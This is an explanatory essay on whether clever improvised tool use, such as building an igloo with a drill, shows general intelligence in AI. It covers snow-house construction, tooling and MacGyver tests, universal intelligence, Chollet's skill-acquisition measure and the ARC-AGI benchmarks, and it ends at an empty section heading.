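# The "AI can build an igloo with a drill" comparison: what clever tool use shows about general intelligence

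## What the igloo-and-drill comparison claims

General intelligence is the ability to cope with a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. People who argue over whether an AI system has it often cite a single vivid feat as evidence. Building an igloo with a drill is such a feat, because the builder succeeds with the wrong tool. The phrase has no known published source and works best as an informal example. What the feat would show depends partly on what general intelligence is. Some writers identify it with improvisation, others with learning new skills efficiently or having a broad range of abilities. A more sceptical view holds that much of what looks like one mind's cleverness comes from the culture and tools around it.

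Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level or above. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people who talk about AGI often disagree about what it is. They take one common definition, an AI that can do everything a human can do, and ask whether humans are truly general. Narrow success is good performance on one task or one kind of task, whatever produced it. A pocket calculator has narrow success at arithmetic, but a generally intelligent system would have many narrow successes too, so a single success doesn't show which kind of system produced it.

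The comparison can be used to praise an AI system or play down its abilities. Someone who means it as praise is saying that the system can use any tool to reach any goal. Liu, in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, announced that AGI had arrived and defined it in a similar way, as "the ability to figure things out". Liu disputes the announcement, having found that several AI models dismissed a real and fast-moving political crisis as a fabrication.

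Someone who uses the phrase to play down a system's achievement means that the system got its result by an odd route. It drilled hundreds of holes to build the igloo when a saw would have done the job quickly, and the speaker attributes the result to stubbornness, luck, or a great deal of computation. The two speakers could be looking at the same igloo and disagree about what produced it, which nobody can determine from the igloo alone.

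"Tool use" also has two meanings in AI. In the physical sense, it means using an object to change something in the world. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a paper on common sense in AI, notes that researchers long treated this ability as a hallmark of human intelligence. In the software sense, a language model sends a request to a program, such as a search engine or a calculator, and uses the result. Skill at calling software is weak evidence of skill with objects. An affordance is an action that an object's properties make possible for a given user. A drill affords piercing to anyone who can hold it and pull the trigger, but it affords nothing to a chatbot without hands.

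How much credit a tool user deserves also depends on who chose the tool. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) borrows a scale from psychology that has three modes of tool use. Assistive use is passive, like walking under a covered corridor in the rain. Arbitrary use requires active handling, like driving a car. In free use, the user understands the available tools and picks one to suit the situation, as a cook does with a new dish. A system that looked around a shed and chose the drill would be showing free use, while one that was given the drill and instructions would be closer to arbitrary use.

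### The argument in steps

On the praising reading, the argument from igloo to intelligence has four steps, and each rests on a premise that usually goes unspoken.

1. The task was unfamiliar. This assumes that the system had not met igloo building, or anything close to it, before.
2. The tool was unsuited to the task. This assumes that the wrong tool made the task much harder, and harder in a way that takes thought to overcome and not just effort.
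3. The system succeeded. This assumes that the success was its own, and that nobody else supplied the plan, chose the snow or picked out the best of fifty attempts.
4. Therefore the system has a general ability. This assumes that nothing narrower could have produced the same result, and that whatever worked on the igloo would work on other tasks with other tools.

The argument depends most on the step from one feat to a general ability. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (2019), a paper on agents that learn by trial and reward, sets a stricter standard, counting an animal or artificial agent as a tool user only if it can systematically solve a variety of tasks. By that standard, one igloo would not establish tool use, let alone general intelligence. A defender of the argument can reply that a single feat might be so hard that only a general system could manage it. This seems right in principle,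 since how far one success should change a belief is a question of probability, but the argument then depends on how hard it is to build an igloo with a drill and which parts of the task are hard.

### How a snow house goes up

The builder first looks for the right snow. In *A lost art in the Arctic*, Smith (2017) describes watching Adami Sakiagak, an Inuit builder in northern Quebec, push a saw into one drift after another until he found snow that was solid but not too dense. Wind makes such snow by driving fine ice crystals into a compact layer, so snow that has settled in still air is no use. *Future Architecture, Ancient Wisdom* (Mackin, 2017), a study of reconstructed Arctic shelters, adds that the snow should come from a single storm so that its consistency is even.

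The next step is cutting the blocks. Sakiagak drew a circle on the snow while a friend cut blocks with a carpenter's saw. Block sizes vary. The Geophysical Institute's *Building a Snow House*, which describes the polar explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson's method, recommends blocks 4 inches thick, 15 to 20 inches wide and 20 to 35 inches long. Tookillkee Tiquktak, an Inuit builder featured in *Fine Homebuilding* magazine, used blocks measuring 36 by 20 by 7 inches and set twelve of them in the first ring.

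The builder trims the first few blocks of the ring into a ramp, and the next course climbs it, so the wall rises as one continuous spiral. A person who knew igloos only from pictures would probably miss this step. The spiral gives every new block a neighbour to lean against, which the first block of a separate ring would lack, and it left Sakiagak only one loose end to look after at a time. He bevelled the top edges inward so that each course leaned further than the one below, and by the third or fourth row he was laying blocks at 45 degrees to the ground. He trimmed the closing block above his own head, from inside. Loose snow fills the cracks. The wall is a true arch and needs no scaffolding, as Chest of Books' *How To Make An Eskimo Snow House* points out.

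The profile of the dome matters as much as the spiral. Handy (1973), in *The Igloo and the Natural Bridge as Ultimate Structures*, explains that an igloo is not the hemisphere of popular drawings. Its outline is close to a catenary, the curve of a chain hanging from its two ends, whose height is

y = a cosh(x/a),

where a larger value of a gives a flatter curve. A hanging chain carries only tension. Turn the same curve upside down and it carries only compression, which packed snow withstands far better than it withstands pulling. The lower wall of a hemisphere tends to spread outward, which puts its rings of blocks under tension. In the shape that Handy describes, the ring tension and the bending disappear, and the wall neither caves in nor bulges. Mackin is blunt about the alternatives: an igloo with any other profile, or without the spiral, fails.

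### What a drill could contribute

Quarry workers split stone by drilling a row of holes, which weakens the stone along that line. A builder might be able to free blocks of hard, wind-packed snow the same way, by drilling around each block and levering it out, but it is unclear whether the snow would break cleanly enough.

Suppose a builder cuts blocks 30 inches long and 4 inches thick from the edge of a trench, using a long one-inch bit to drill a hole every two inches. Each block needs about fifteen holes along the back and four across the two ends, or roughly twenty in total, with the base left to snap. A small house on Stefansson's plan has four tiers. With twelve blocks in the lowest tier and fewer in each one above, it needs perhaps forty blocks and 800 holes. At ten seconds a hole, the drilling takes a little over two hours. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that an ordinary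 drill would be clumsy though not hopeless. The builder could also drag the spinning bit along an edge to rough out a bevel, but a knife would make a better one.

A coring drill, the kind glaciologists use, is probably worse, though it looks more promising. The Ice Drilling Program's *Prairie Dog Drill* describes one that brings up cylinders 98 millimetres across and a metre long from solid ice and from firn, which is old, compacted snow. Cylinders have no flat sides, so the builder would have to carve each one before stacking it.

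Neither drill helps with choosing the snow, starting the spiral, setting the lean of each course or keeping the dome to its profile. The builder has to know how to do these things beforehand or learn from collapses. Most of the difficulty lies in these steps, and the cutter seems to be the least important part of the job, judging by the history of the craft. Inuit builders replaced walrus-tusk knives with carpenter's saws and went on building the same house. Stefansson's method uses a butcher knife or a machete, and the Missouri Department of Conservation tells beginners that a bread knife will do.

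Know-how is much harder to replace. Mackin reports that Inuit elders and townspeople in Cambridge Bay, in the Canadian Arctic, tried to build an igloo 12 feet across in November 2015 and could not finish it. The following April, the project brought in Attima Hadlari, an expert Inuit igloo builder, to build one. A skilled builder can make an igloo that sleeps a family of four or five with about five hours of labour. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but Mackin attributes the failure to imperfect form and technique and does not blame the tools.

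One tool that does make igloos easier to build is the Icebox, a sliding mould on a pivoting rod, reviewed in Backpacking Light's *Grand Shelters Icebox Igloo Building Tool Review*. The user packs snow into the mould where each block is to sit, and the rod sets the geometry. Even so, the review warns that there is a lot of technique to master, and the tool comes with a 20-page instruction book. The Icebox's designers built part of the knowledge of igloos into the tool, whereas someone using a drill has to supply all of it.

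The praising argument assumes that the wrong tool made the task much harder to think through. This premise looks weak, since the drill mostly makes the work slower. The one real insight is that a tool for making holes can also make a straight break, which is modest but genuine improvisation.

The premise that the task is unfamiliar is weaker. Stefansson's method fits on a single page. Smithsonian magazine's *Here's How to Build an Igloo* presents a film of two Inuit men building one in 1949 and notes that there are plenty of other guides. If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training data very probably included several of these guides, and only the drill would be new.

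### Describing, carrying out and inventing

"It can build an igloo with a drill" could refer to any of three feats. A chatbot could describe a sound procedure, a robot could build an igloo that stands, or a system that nobody taught about igloos could invent the method, working out the spiral of blocks and the dome's profile for itself.

Describing how to build an igloo is the easiest part to fake, or at least to overrate. A plan for a hemispherical igloo reads just as well as a plan for one that will stay up, and a reader who has never cut a snow block may not notice the difference, so building the igloo is a stricter test than reading the plan.

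Carrying out a plan involves perception, force and balance, but it may need little invention. The University of Montpellier's *Teaching Robots to Improvise (Using Tools)* divides a robot's improvised tool use into four parts. The robot must recognize that it cannot do the task without a tool, find a suitable object, work out how to use it, and then perform the actions. The article describes finding the object and working out its use as the fundamental cognitive challenges, and reports that robots are much worse at them than people. In the igloo example, whoever says "use a drill" has already found the object, so the system only has to work out how to use it and perform the actions.

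AIhub's *Robots that learn to use improvised tools* (2019) describes a robot that learned from a mix of demonstrations and its own undirected experience. It could use objects it had not seen before as tools, improvise when no ordinary tool was at hand, and decide whether a tool was worth using. Few people would call that robot generally intelligent, so it is evidence against the premise that improvised tool use requires general intelligence. However, its tasks were far simpler than building an igloo, so it does not settle what that would require.

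Inventing the igloo from nothing would be by far the most impressive feat, but hardly any human has done it. The engineers Smith cites credit the design to trial and error among the Inuit, and Sakiagak learned it from his father. A critic who demands invention from an AI system is therefore setting a test that Sakiagak has never had to pass.

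## The case that improvising with tools is a sign of general intelligence

Sakiagak never had to invent the igloo, but he could have gone out to build one and found that he had left his saw at home. People who treat improvisation as the mark of general intelligence are interested in what a builder does in that situation. A routine is a stored sequence of actions that works while certain conditions hold, and the routine for cutting snow blocks needs something to cut with. A builder who knew only the routine would have to stop. To carry on with a drill, he would need something more, presumably some grasp of what the saw was doing and which other objects could do it. This is improvised tool use, which means using an object for a purpose that its maker did not intend and that nobody taught the user.

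The strongest argument for this view rests on the number of possible situations. A designer who foresees the missing saw can store a second routine for that case, and a third in case the knife is missing too, but there are soon too many cases to plan for. Ten loose parts allow nearly ten million ordered arrangements of two or more, even before considering their uses. A system that keeps coping as its usual tools disappear must therefore be working out its answers from the properties of objects rather than looking them up. Those properties matter in most physical tasks, so the same ability should be useful well beyond building with snow.

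The argument from numbers only gets going when the successes are many and the tools vary, so a single igloo can't carry it.

### Bees, beavers and humans

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2011 chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes a similar point by comparing species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither builds what the other does, but humans can learn to build both by watching. Yudkowsky has also described a human who looks at the hive and the dam and imagines a gigantic dam braced inside with honeycomb.

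Bees build hives and beavers build dams by evolved instinct, but humans have no instinct for either, so whatever lets them build both must work in domains their genes never prepared them for. The honeycomb dam comes closest to improvisation, because the human carries a solution from one setting to another, much as the drill user borrows the quarry worker's row of holes.

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a related account in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed, although their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. On this account, generality comes in degrees. The chess computer Deep Blue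 could not play checkers, whereas the methods behind AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, also worked for chess and Atari games.

The same page describes two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere. Beth can also plan another route when a road is closed and Alice's directions stop working, which is rather like improvising when a tool is missing.

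These comparisons support a link between flexibility and general intelligence, but they give less support to the igloo as evidence, because each of them depends on variety. A human who builds one dam has done nothing that a beaver can't do, and looks different only after also building the hive, the submarine and the rocket. If Anyone Builds It also concedes that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. It advises readers to ask how much a system learns instead of how much it knows, which would apply equally well to a system that never used a tool.

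### Grading machines by their tools

In *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents*, the computer scientists St. Amant and Wood (2005) proposed measuring the intelligence of artificial agents by what they can do with physical tools. They cautioned that tool use alone can reveal little about intelligence. Some wasps pound earth into their nests with a pebble, yet according to the paper, these wasps cannot learn at all. A programmer could presumably build the same kind of behaviour into a robot.

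The proposed "tooling test" has stages. The examiner gives the subject a goal and blocks the way with an obstacle that a tool can overcome.

- In simple tool use, the subject can see how the tool works, as when it pokes an object out of reach with a pole or levers up a heavy lid.
- In tool construction, it has to make or modify the tool. A wrench may be too short to turn a bolt until the subject slides a length of pipe over the handle.
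- In non-transparent tool use, part of the mechanism is out of sight, as in picking a lock or fishing for a wire inside a wall. If the subject gets stuck, a helper can demonstrate the solution, and the examiner then alters the mechanism to find out how much the subject has generalized.
- In collaborative tool use, the helper attempts a task that needs a second pair of hands, and the subject has to recognize the goal and contribute without instructions.

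The examiner also needs to know what the subject's body can do and what goals it might plausibly have, since a small child's failure to drive a railway spike with a sledgehammer shows nothing about the child's intelligence. St. Amant and Wood compare this test, which produces a grade, favourably with the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Their test has a plain criterion of success and does not require knowledge of current events or human relationships. They would also accept completely unexpected solutions as evidence of intelligence, so their view does not support dismissing the drilled igloo because the builder's method was odd.

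They defend the whole approach with a fanciful example. If aliens landed in a working spaceship, people would have strong evidence that the aliens were intelligent without exchanging a word with them. This seems right, but building a spaceship means solving thousands of problems in many fields. The igloo is much closer to the pole than to the spaceship. Its builder uses the drill without modifying it and can see what it does, so as far as the tool goes, the feat belongs to the first stage.

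That stage is not very demanding. The paper reports that existing robots could already pass a simple version of the test in 2005. The thesis *Effective Tool Use in a Habile Agent* (2005) describes a Sony Aibo robot dog that picks up a stick to reach things beyond its range.

The order of the stages is also questionable. St. Amant and Wood say that each stage gives evidence of greater intelligence than the one before, but they don't test this, and one of their own observations from animal research is evidence against it. Dogs beat chimpanzees at some tasks that involve keeping track of hidden objects, although chimpanzees are generally more intelligent and far better with tools. If an animal can be better at tool use but worse at tracking objects, a machine's abilities could be similarly uneven, and doing well at one stage would not guarantee that it could pass the stages below.

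### The MacGyver Test

A more exact proposal is named after *MacGyver*, a 1980s television series about a secret agent who escapes from danger with paper clips and rubber bands. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) starts with a more ordinary example, in which a person removes lint from a suit by winding duct tape onto its roll sticky side out and rolling it over the cloth. Sarathy and Scheutz wanted to define mathematically a test that a machine could pass only by being resourceful in this way.

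The definition uses classical planning, a branch of AI that treats solving a problem as finding a sequence of actions. A planning domain has three components:

Σ = (S, A, γ)

S is the set of possible states, and each state is a collection of facts, such as "the block is at location 1". A is the set of actions. The transition function γ gives the state that results when the agent takes an action in a given state. A planning problem adds a starting state s₀ and a goal g, a set of facts the agent has to make true. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if every fact in g is true at the end.

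Ordinary planning calls for no improvisation, because the agent already knows all the actions it will need. Sarathy and Scheutz therefore give each agent two domains. Its world, W, contains everything that an agent with that kind of body could perceive or do. Its subdomain, Σ, contains only the portion that it currently knows about. Let R(W) be the set of states the agent could reach from s₀ using everything in W, and R(Σ) the set it could reach using only what it knows. A MacGyver problem is then one in which

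g holds in no state in R(Σ), but g holds in some state in R(W).

In plain terms, the agent can't solve the problem with its current model of the world, but could if it extended the model. (The published formula asks for g to hold in every state that the agent's ignorance puts out of reach. The worked examples need only one such state.)

Under this definition, whether a task is a MacGyver problem depends on the agent. Picking up a block is not one for a robot vacuum cleaner, which has no arms and could not do it however much it learned. Tightening a screw with a coin is a MacGyver problem for a robot arm that has never seen a coin used as a screwdriver, but only until it learns how. Building an igloo with a drill would likewise be a MacGyver problem for some builders, but ordinary planning for anyone who already knew how quarry workers split stone.

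An agent solves a MacGyver problem through an "insightful strategy", which combines a plan with at least one change to the agent's domain that brings the goal within reach. The change might add a state, an action or a transition. It can come from observation, introspection, advice or instructions, so an agent that reads the answer in a manual meets the definition, as does one that works the answer out. But the argument from improvisation to general intelligence depends mostly on how the agent got the answer, which the definition leaves open.

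### Cup World, step by step

*MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) describes a robot gripper at a table with a block and a cup. The robot knows one action, pick-and-place. If its task is to move the block from location 1 to location 3, it picks the block up and puts it down there. The task becomes a MacGyver problem when the examiner forbids the robot to touch the block.

1. The robot breaks pick-and-place into smaller actions (reach, grasp, lift, move over, set down, release) and plans again. This fails, because grasping the block means touching it.
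2. It sets itself an easier goal, which is to move the block without picking it up.
3. It relaxes a precondition. Moving an object across the table normally requires holding it, and by dropping that requirement the robot gets a new action, nudging.
4. It tries nudging the cup and notices that the cup changes location without leaving the table. It can now solve the easier problem.
5. It relaxes other preconditions, including the rule that it may set things down only on a clear spot. It turns the cup over on top of the block, and the block disappears from view.
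6. It guesses at a new relation between cup and block to account for the disappearance, and forms a new action, covering. A human helper may give the relation its name, "enclosed".

With more experiments, the robot learns that nudging a cup also moves a block underneath it. It can then solve the original problem with ordinary planning, by covering the block with the cup and sliding the cup to location 3.

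The example shows clearly what extending a model could involve. It is weaker as evidence that a machine can do it, because Sarathy and Scheutz worked through the steps on paper, already knowing the answer. A robot without that knowledge could relax many preconditions before finding that it should turn the cup over, and the formalism doesn't specify which to relax first.

A program can always decide whether a given problem is a MacGyver problem, at least in a finite world, by searching every possibility. But the decision is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A stuck agent therefore has no efficient way, in general, to tell whether it is missing an idea or attempting something impossible. It has to rely on rules of thumb like the six in the list, and the authors think that even one problem will usually need several of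 them.

### Running the test

The examiner presents a problem that is unsolvable with the agent's initial knowledge and watches how the agent responds. The 2017 version requires a body: the agent has to generate a strategy, carry it out with real objects and remember what it learned, so that it solves similar problems more efficiently later. (A later dataset called MACGYVER puts improvisation problems to language models in writing.) A judge follows the attempt and scores the agent's progress. If ω is the strategy so far, the score is

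M(ω) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · R_μ

where the sum runs over hypotheses μ about what sort of agent would behave in this way. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis, the length of the shortest program that computes it, so simple explanations of the behaviour count for more than elaborate ones. R_μ stands for how resourceful the agent is.

No program can compute K exactly, although approximations exist. The larger problem is that Sarathy and Scheutz leave R_μ as a placeholder. They suggest that it should be proportional to the agent's resourcefulness and creativity, which the test was supposed to measure. The formula gives the judge a way to weigh rival explanations of the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't define resourcefulness.

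The judge also needs a full account of the agent's initial knowledge. This is easy to get for a robot with a hand-written list of actions, because the judge can read the list, but nobody could write such a list for a language model trained on much of the web. That limit is serious in practice, because language models are the systems people now argue about. In the igloo case, a judge who doesn't know whether the training data included the row-of-holes trick can't tell whether building the igloo was a MacGyver problem for the model.

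### Degrees of improvisation

Some improvisations depart further from normal practice than others. Nair, Balloch and Chernova (2019), in *Tool Macgyvering*, describe any use of a tool as a combination of an object, an action and an effect. In their standard case, joining two boards, the object is a screwdriver, the action is turning and the effect is a tightened screw. They then ask how much of this combination the improviser has to change. At each level of change, the improviser may find a substitute or may have to construct one.

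| Level | What changes | Substitution | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The object | Turn the screw with a knife | Turn it with a coin held in a clothespin |
| 2 | The object and the action | Hit the screw in with a hammer | Hit it in with a hammer made from a stick and a rock |
| 3 | The object, the action and the effect | Tie the boards together with rope | Knit yarn into rope, then tie the boards |

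At the third level, only the goal remains. Nair and colleagues argue that each level is harder than the last because the agent needs a deeper understanding of its goal and of how its actions achieve it.

By this classification, building an igloo with a drill is a Level 2 substitution. The drill replaces the saw, and drilling and levering replace sawing, but the effect is still to free a block of snow from the drift. A builder who packed loose snow into moulds instead of cutting blocks would be at Level 3.

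The team built a system for Level 1 only. It controls a robot arm and takes as input a three-dimensional model of the tool the robot lacks, such as a hammer. The program divides the model into parts, typically a handle and a head, and fits a simple geometric shape to each. It does the same for the objects on the table, then ranks combinations of objects by how closely they match the real tool in shape, size and proportion. If it has data on where the objects can attach to one another, it uses that too. The robot assembles the best candidate and tests it. Its first hammer fell apart on impact, but its second, with one part replaced, worked. The robot made three kinds of tool this way.

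The program considers only new tools with as many parts as the old one. With ten objects and a two-part tool, this cuts nearly ten million arrangements to 90, which a computer can rank at once. The robot did not retrieve a stored routine for making its hammer, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. The argument from numbers relies on the assumption that a system that doesn't retrieve its answers must work them out with an ability useful almost anywhere, but this robot uses a narrower ability to match shapes.

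A defender can fairly reply that people did the hardest thinking for the shape-matching program. They chose the goal, decided that it should imitate a hammer, and supplied a model of one. A system that decided for itself that the boards needed rope, and the next day found an equally good solution to a very different problem, would be much harder to explain as shape matching. I think this is the best version of the case for improvisation, but it relies on the range of problems the system can solve rather than the cleverness of one solution.

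### How many problems make an agent "general"?

Sarathy and Scheutz begin their 2018 essay by claiming that resourcefulness, improvisation and creative problem solving capture what general intelligence is. They also write that an agent which can learn enough to make an unsolvable problem tractable has "the general ability to solve open-world problems". Their formalism doesn't establish this, because a MacGyver problem has only one agent, one starting state and one goal. The definitions don't specify how many such problems an agent must solve or how much they must differ, so a robot that could solve only Cup World would still have solved a MacGyver problem.

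The essay later says that no universal strategy solves every MacGyver problem, and that no one had yet achieved a generalizable solution to one. It doesn't recommend a single measure of success but sketches three kinds. The first considers the difficulty of the problem, the second the elegance of the solution, and the third the agent's limitations and whether it uses what it learned on one task in another. The framework is general in that it can describe a problem in any domain, but an agent that solves one problem may still be narrow. The essay treats whether that agent could solve other MacGyver problems of similar difficulty as an open question.

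The 2017 paper presents the MacGyver Test as a subset of Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to do everything that real people do. The MacGyver Test measures only resourcefulness and resilience.

In their survey *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022) object that the definition of a MacGyver problem covers planning but not learning, and gives the agent no method for changing what it knows. They widen the definition to include any process that takes the agent from its current concepts to new ones that make the goal achievable. In their example, a robot has to leave a room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. The robot knows how to push a box to an empty spot, and the creative step is to push it onto the switch. Gizzi and colleagues note that the robot could discover this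 by pushing the box around until it happened to land there, though in a larger room that would take far too long. The wider definition therefore includes solutions found by luck when the room is small enough and, like the original, doesn't explain what would make the robot general.

Bringsjord (2012), in *Psychometric Artificial General Intelligence*, presents the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a test he devised with John Licato. The room contains a fixed set of ingredients, which the agent knows in advance, and the agent is generally intelligent if and only if it can pass every test an examiner could construct from them. This standard is definite, but no examiner could finish administering all the tests, and a person who failed one especially hard test would not count as generally intelligent.

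In practice, an examiner can test only a sample of tools and tasks. To find out whether building an igloo with a drill reflected a wider ability, the examiner could replace the drill with a shovel, then change the task from building a shelter to building a bridge, and record which changes stopped the builder.

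## The case that general intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills

An examiner who swaps tools and tasks finds out which problems a builder can solve, but not how much preparation the builder needed. Some researchers think preparation matters most, because they define general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills with little prior knowledge or practice. By that definition, building an igloo with a drill is impressive if the builder worked out the method in an afternoon, and much less impressive after years of training. This section begins with an older definition, which ignores preparation and counts only how well an agent performs.

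### Performance across every environment

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit humans, animals and machines. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then define it mathematically. The agent takes actions, and its environment sends back observations and numerical rewards. In one example, the agent repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent would notice after a while and change its guess.

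The measure adds up the agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
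- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity (its shortest-program length, as in the MacGyver Test's scoring rule), measured in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but hardly anyone would predict that. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average under this weighting.

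Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess but little anywhere else, and chess is so complex that it has little weight in the score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that records which actions have earned the most reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program can exploit easy patterns almost anywhere, even though it would be hopeless at chess.

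Building an igloo with a drill would also add almost nothing to the total. Even if a program could describe the snow, the weather and the drill in 1,000 bits, success there would contribute at most 2^(−1000), a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit. A small contribution is reasonable, since no single environment should count for much in a measure of generality, but the same weighting can let a few extremely simple environments dominate the total.

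Nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute K. Legg and Hutter accept this and present Υ as a definition rather than a practical test. It is a more awkward problem that the length of a program depends on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But every bit halves the weight, so a difference of 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

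Υ also does not depend on where an agent's ability came from. An agent with the right answers built in can earn at least as much reward as one that has to discover them.

### Why skill is a poor guide

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task (priors) or by supplying more training data. Either way, the system gets better at the task, but its ability to handle anything new may not improve at all.

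Chollet thinks people overlook this because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program may owe its skill to its programmers, in which case the intelligence was mostly theirs. Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is itself the task of learning new skills across a broad range. If he is right, no machine can show general intelligence by building one igloo, no matter how unsuitable the tool.

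The developers' knowledge matters for the same reason. Suppose a programmer expected that the saw might go missing and programmed a robot to drill a row of holes instead. The robot would succeed in a situation it had never met, but only because the programmer had anticipated it. Chollet therefore wants test problems to be new to the developers as well as to the system.

In simplified form, his measure of intelligence is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

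(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The last three quantities all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- Priors are the fraction of that program's information that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, on the same scale. Repetition of something it has already absorbed adds nothing.
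- Generalization difficulty is the fraction that would still be missing if someone had both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets everything right in training.

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The very short rule "everything above zero is true" fits both, but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The simplest solution to past cases may leave out information that future cases require, and the more it leaves out, the higher the task's generalization difficulty.

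The full formula also weights each task by how much people value skill at it and gives a lower score to a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time.

### Two builders with the same igloo

Imagine two robots that build equally good igloos with a drill. The first has trained on thousands of videos of people building with snow, and the second has had no such training. Suppose that built-in knowledge and videos gave the first robot most of what it needed, so that its priors and experience add up to 0.9 and the generalization difficulty is 0.1. Suppose that the second robot had the same built-in knowledge and learned a little from its own collapsed walls, so that its priors and experience add up to 0.3 and the generalization difficulty is 0.7. Since their skill is equal, it drops out of the comparison:

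First robot: 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11

Second robot: 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.33

The second robot scores about 21 times as high for the same igloo. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the measure raises a robot's score for achieving the same result with less. If the second robot's igloo had collapsed hundreds of times, and the robot had learned something each time, its lead would be smaller because it would have had more experience.

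The comparison also depends on how the examiner defines the task. The videos presumably show saws and knives, not drills. If the task is only to cut blocks with a drill, the first robot's training helps much less, and the two robots might score about the same.

Oddly, the measure would give human experts low scores on tasks they have a lot of experience with. Sakiagak learned to build igloos from his father, so he would score low on the task even though his igloo is better than a beginner's. Chollet could correctly reply that this score doesn't measure how quickly Sakiagak learns other things, but many people would count his knowledge as part of his intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet himself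 writes that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for research.

His measure also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it is no easier to compute than Υ, and he admits that quantifying everything a system knows at the start would generally be impractical. In practice, he advises comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that all of them can learn, to see which needs the least experience to reach a given level. This advice excludes the comparison people most want to make, between a language model and a person, because their priors are not similar.

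### What an ARC puzzle asks

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by mirroring it or changing one colour into another. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner from scratch, with the right height and width and every cell correct.

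No two puzzles share a rule, so memorizing old ones should not help much. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols and rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which covers objects, goal-directed behaviour, counting and basic geometry. Chollet believes humans largely have this knowledge from birth. The test is designed to hold priors roughly equal and keep experience small. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, now runs it and has released two more versions.

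- ARC-AGI-1 (2019) is the original set of 1,000 puzzles. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them.
- ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has the same format but larger grids, and it often combines two or more rules in one puzzle. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, add that its designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by brute force. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Scientific American, in *AI’s Achilles Heel*, that 400 people took the test and averaged 66%.
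- ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), these have no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to find out what winning means as well as how to do it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses, not just on whether it finishes.

The number of actions a player takes is a rough stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula. A player that needs 1,000 actions to understand a game has had more practice than one that needs 50. ARC-AGI-3 therefore comes closer than the earlier versions to measuring how efficiently a system learns, although it doesn't measure what the system knew beforehand.

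### The scores so far

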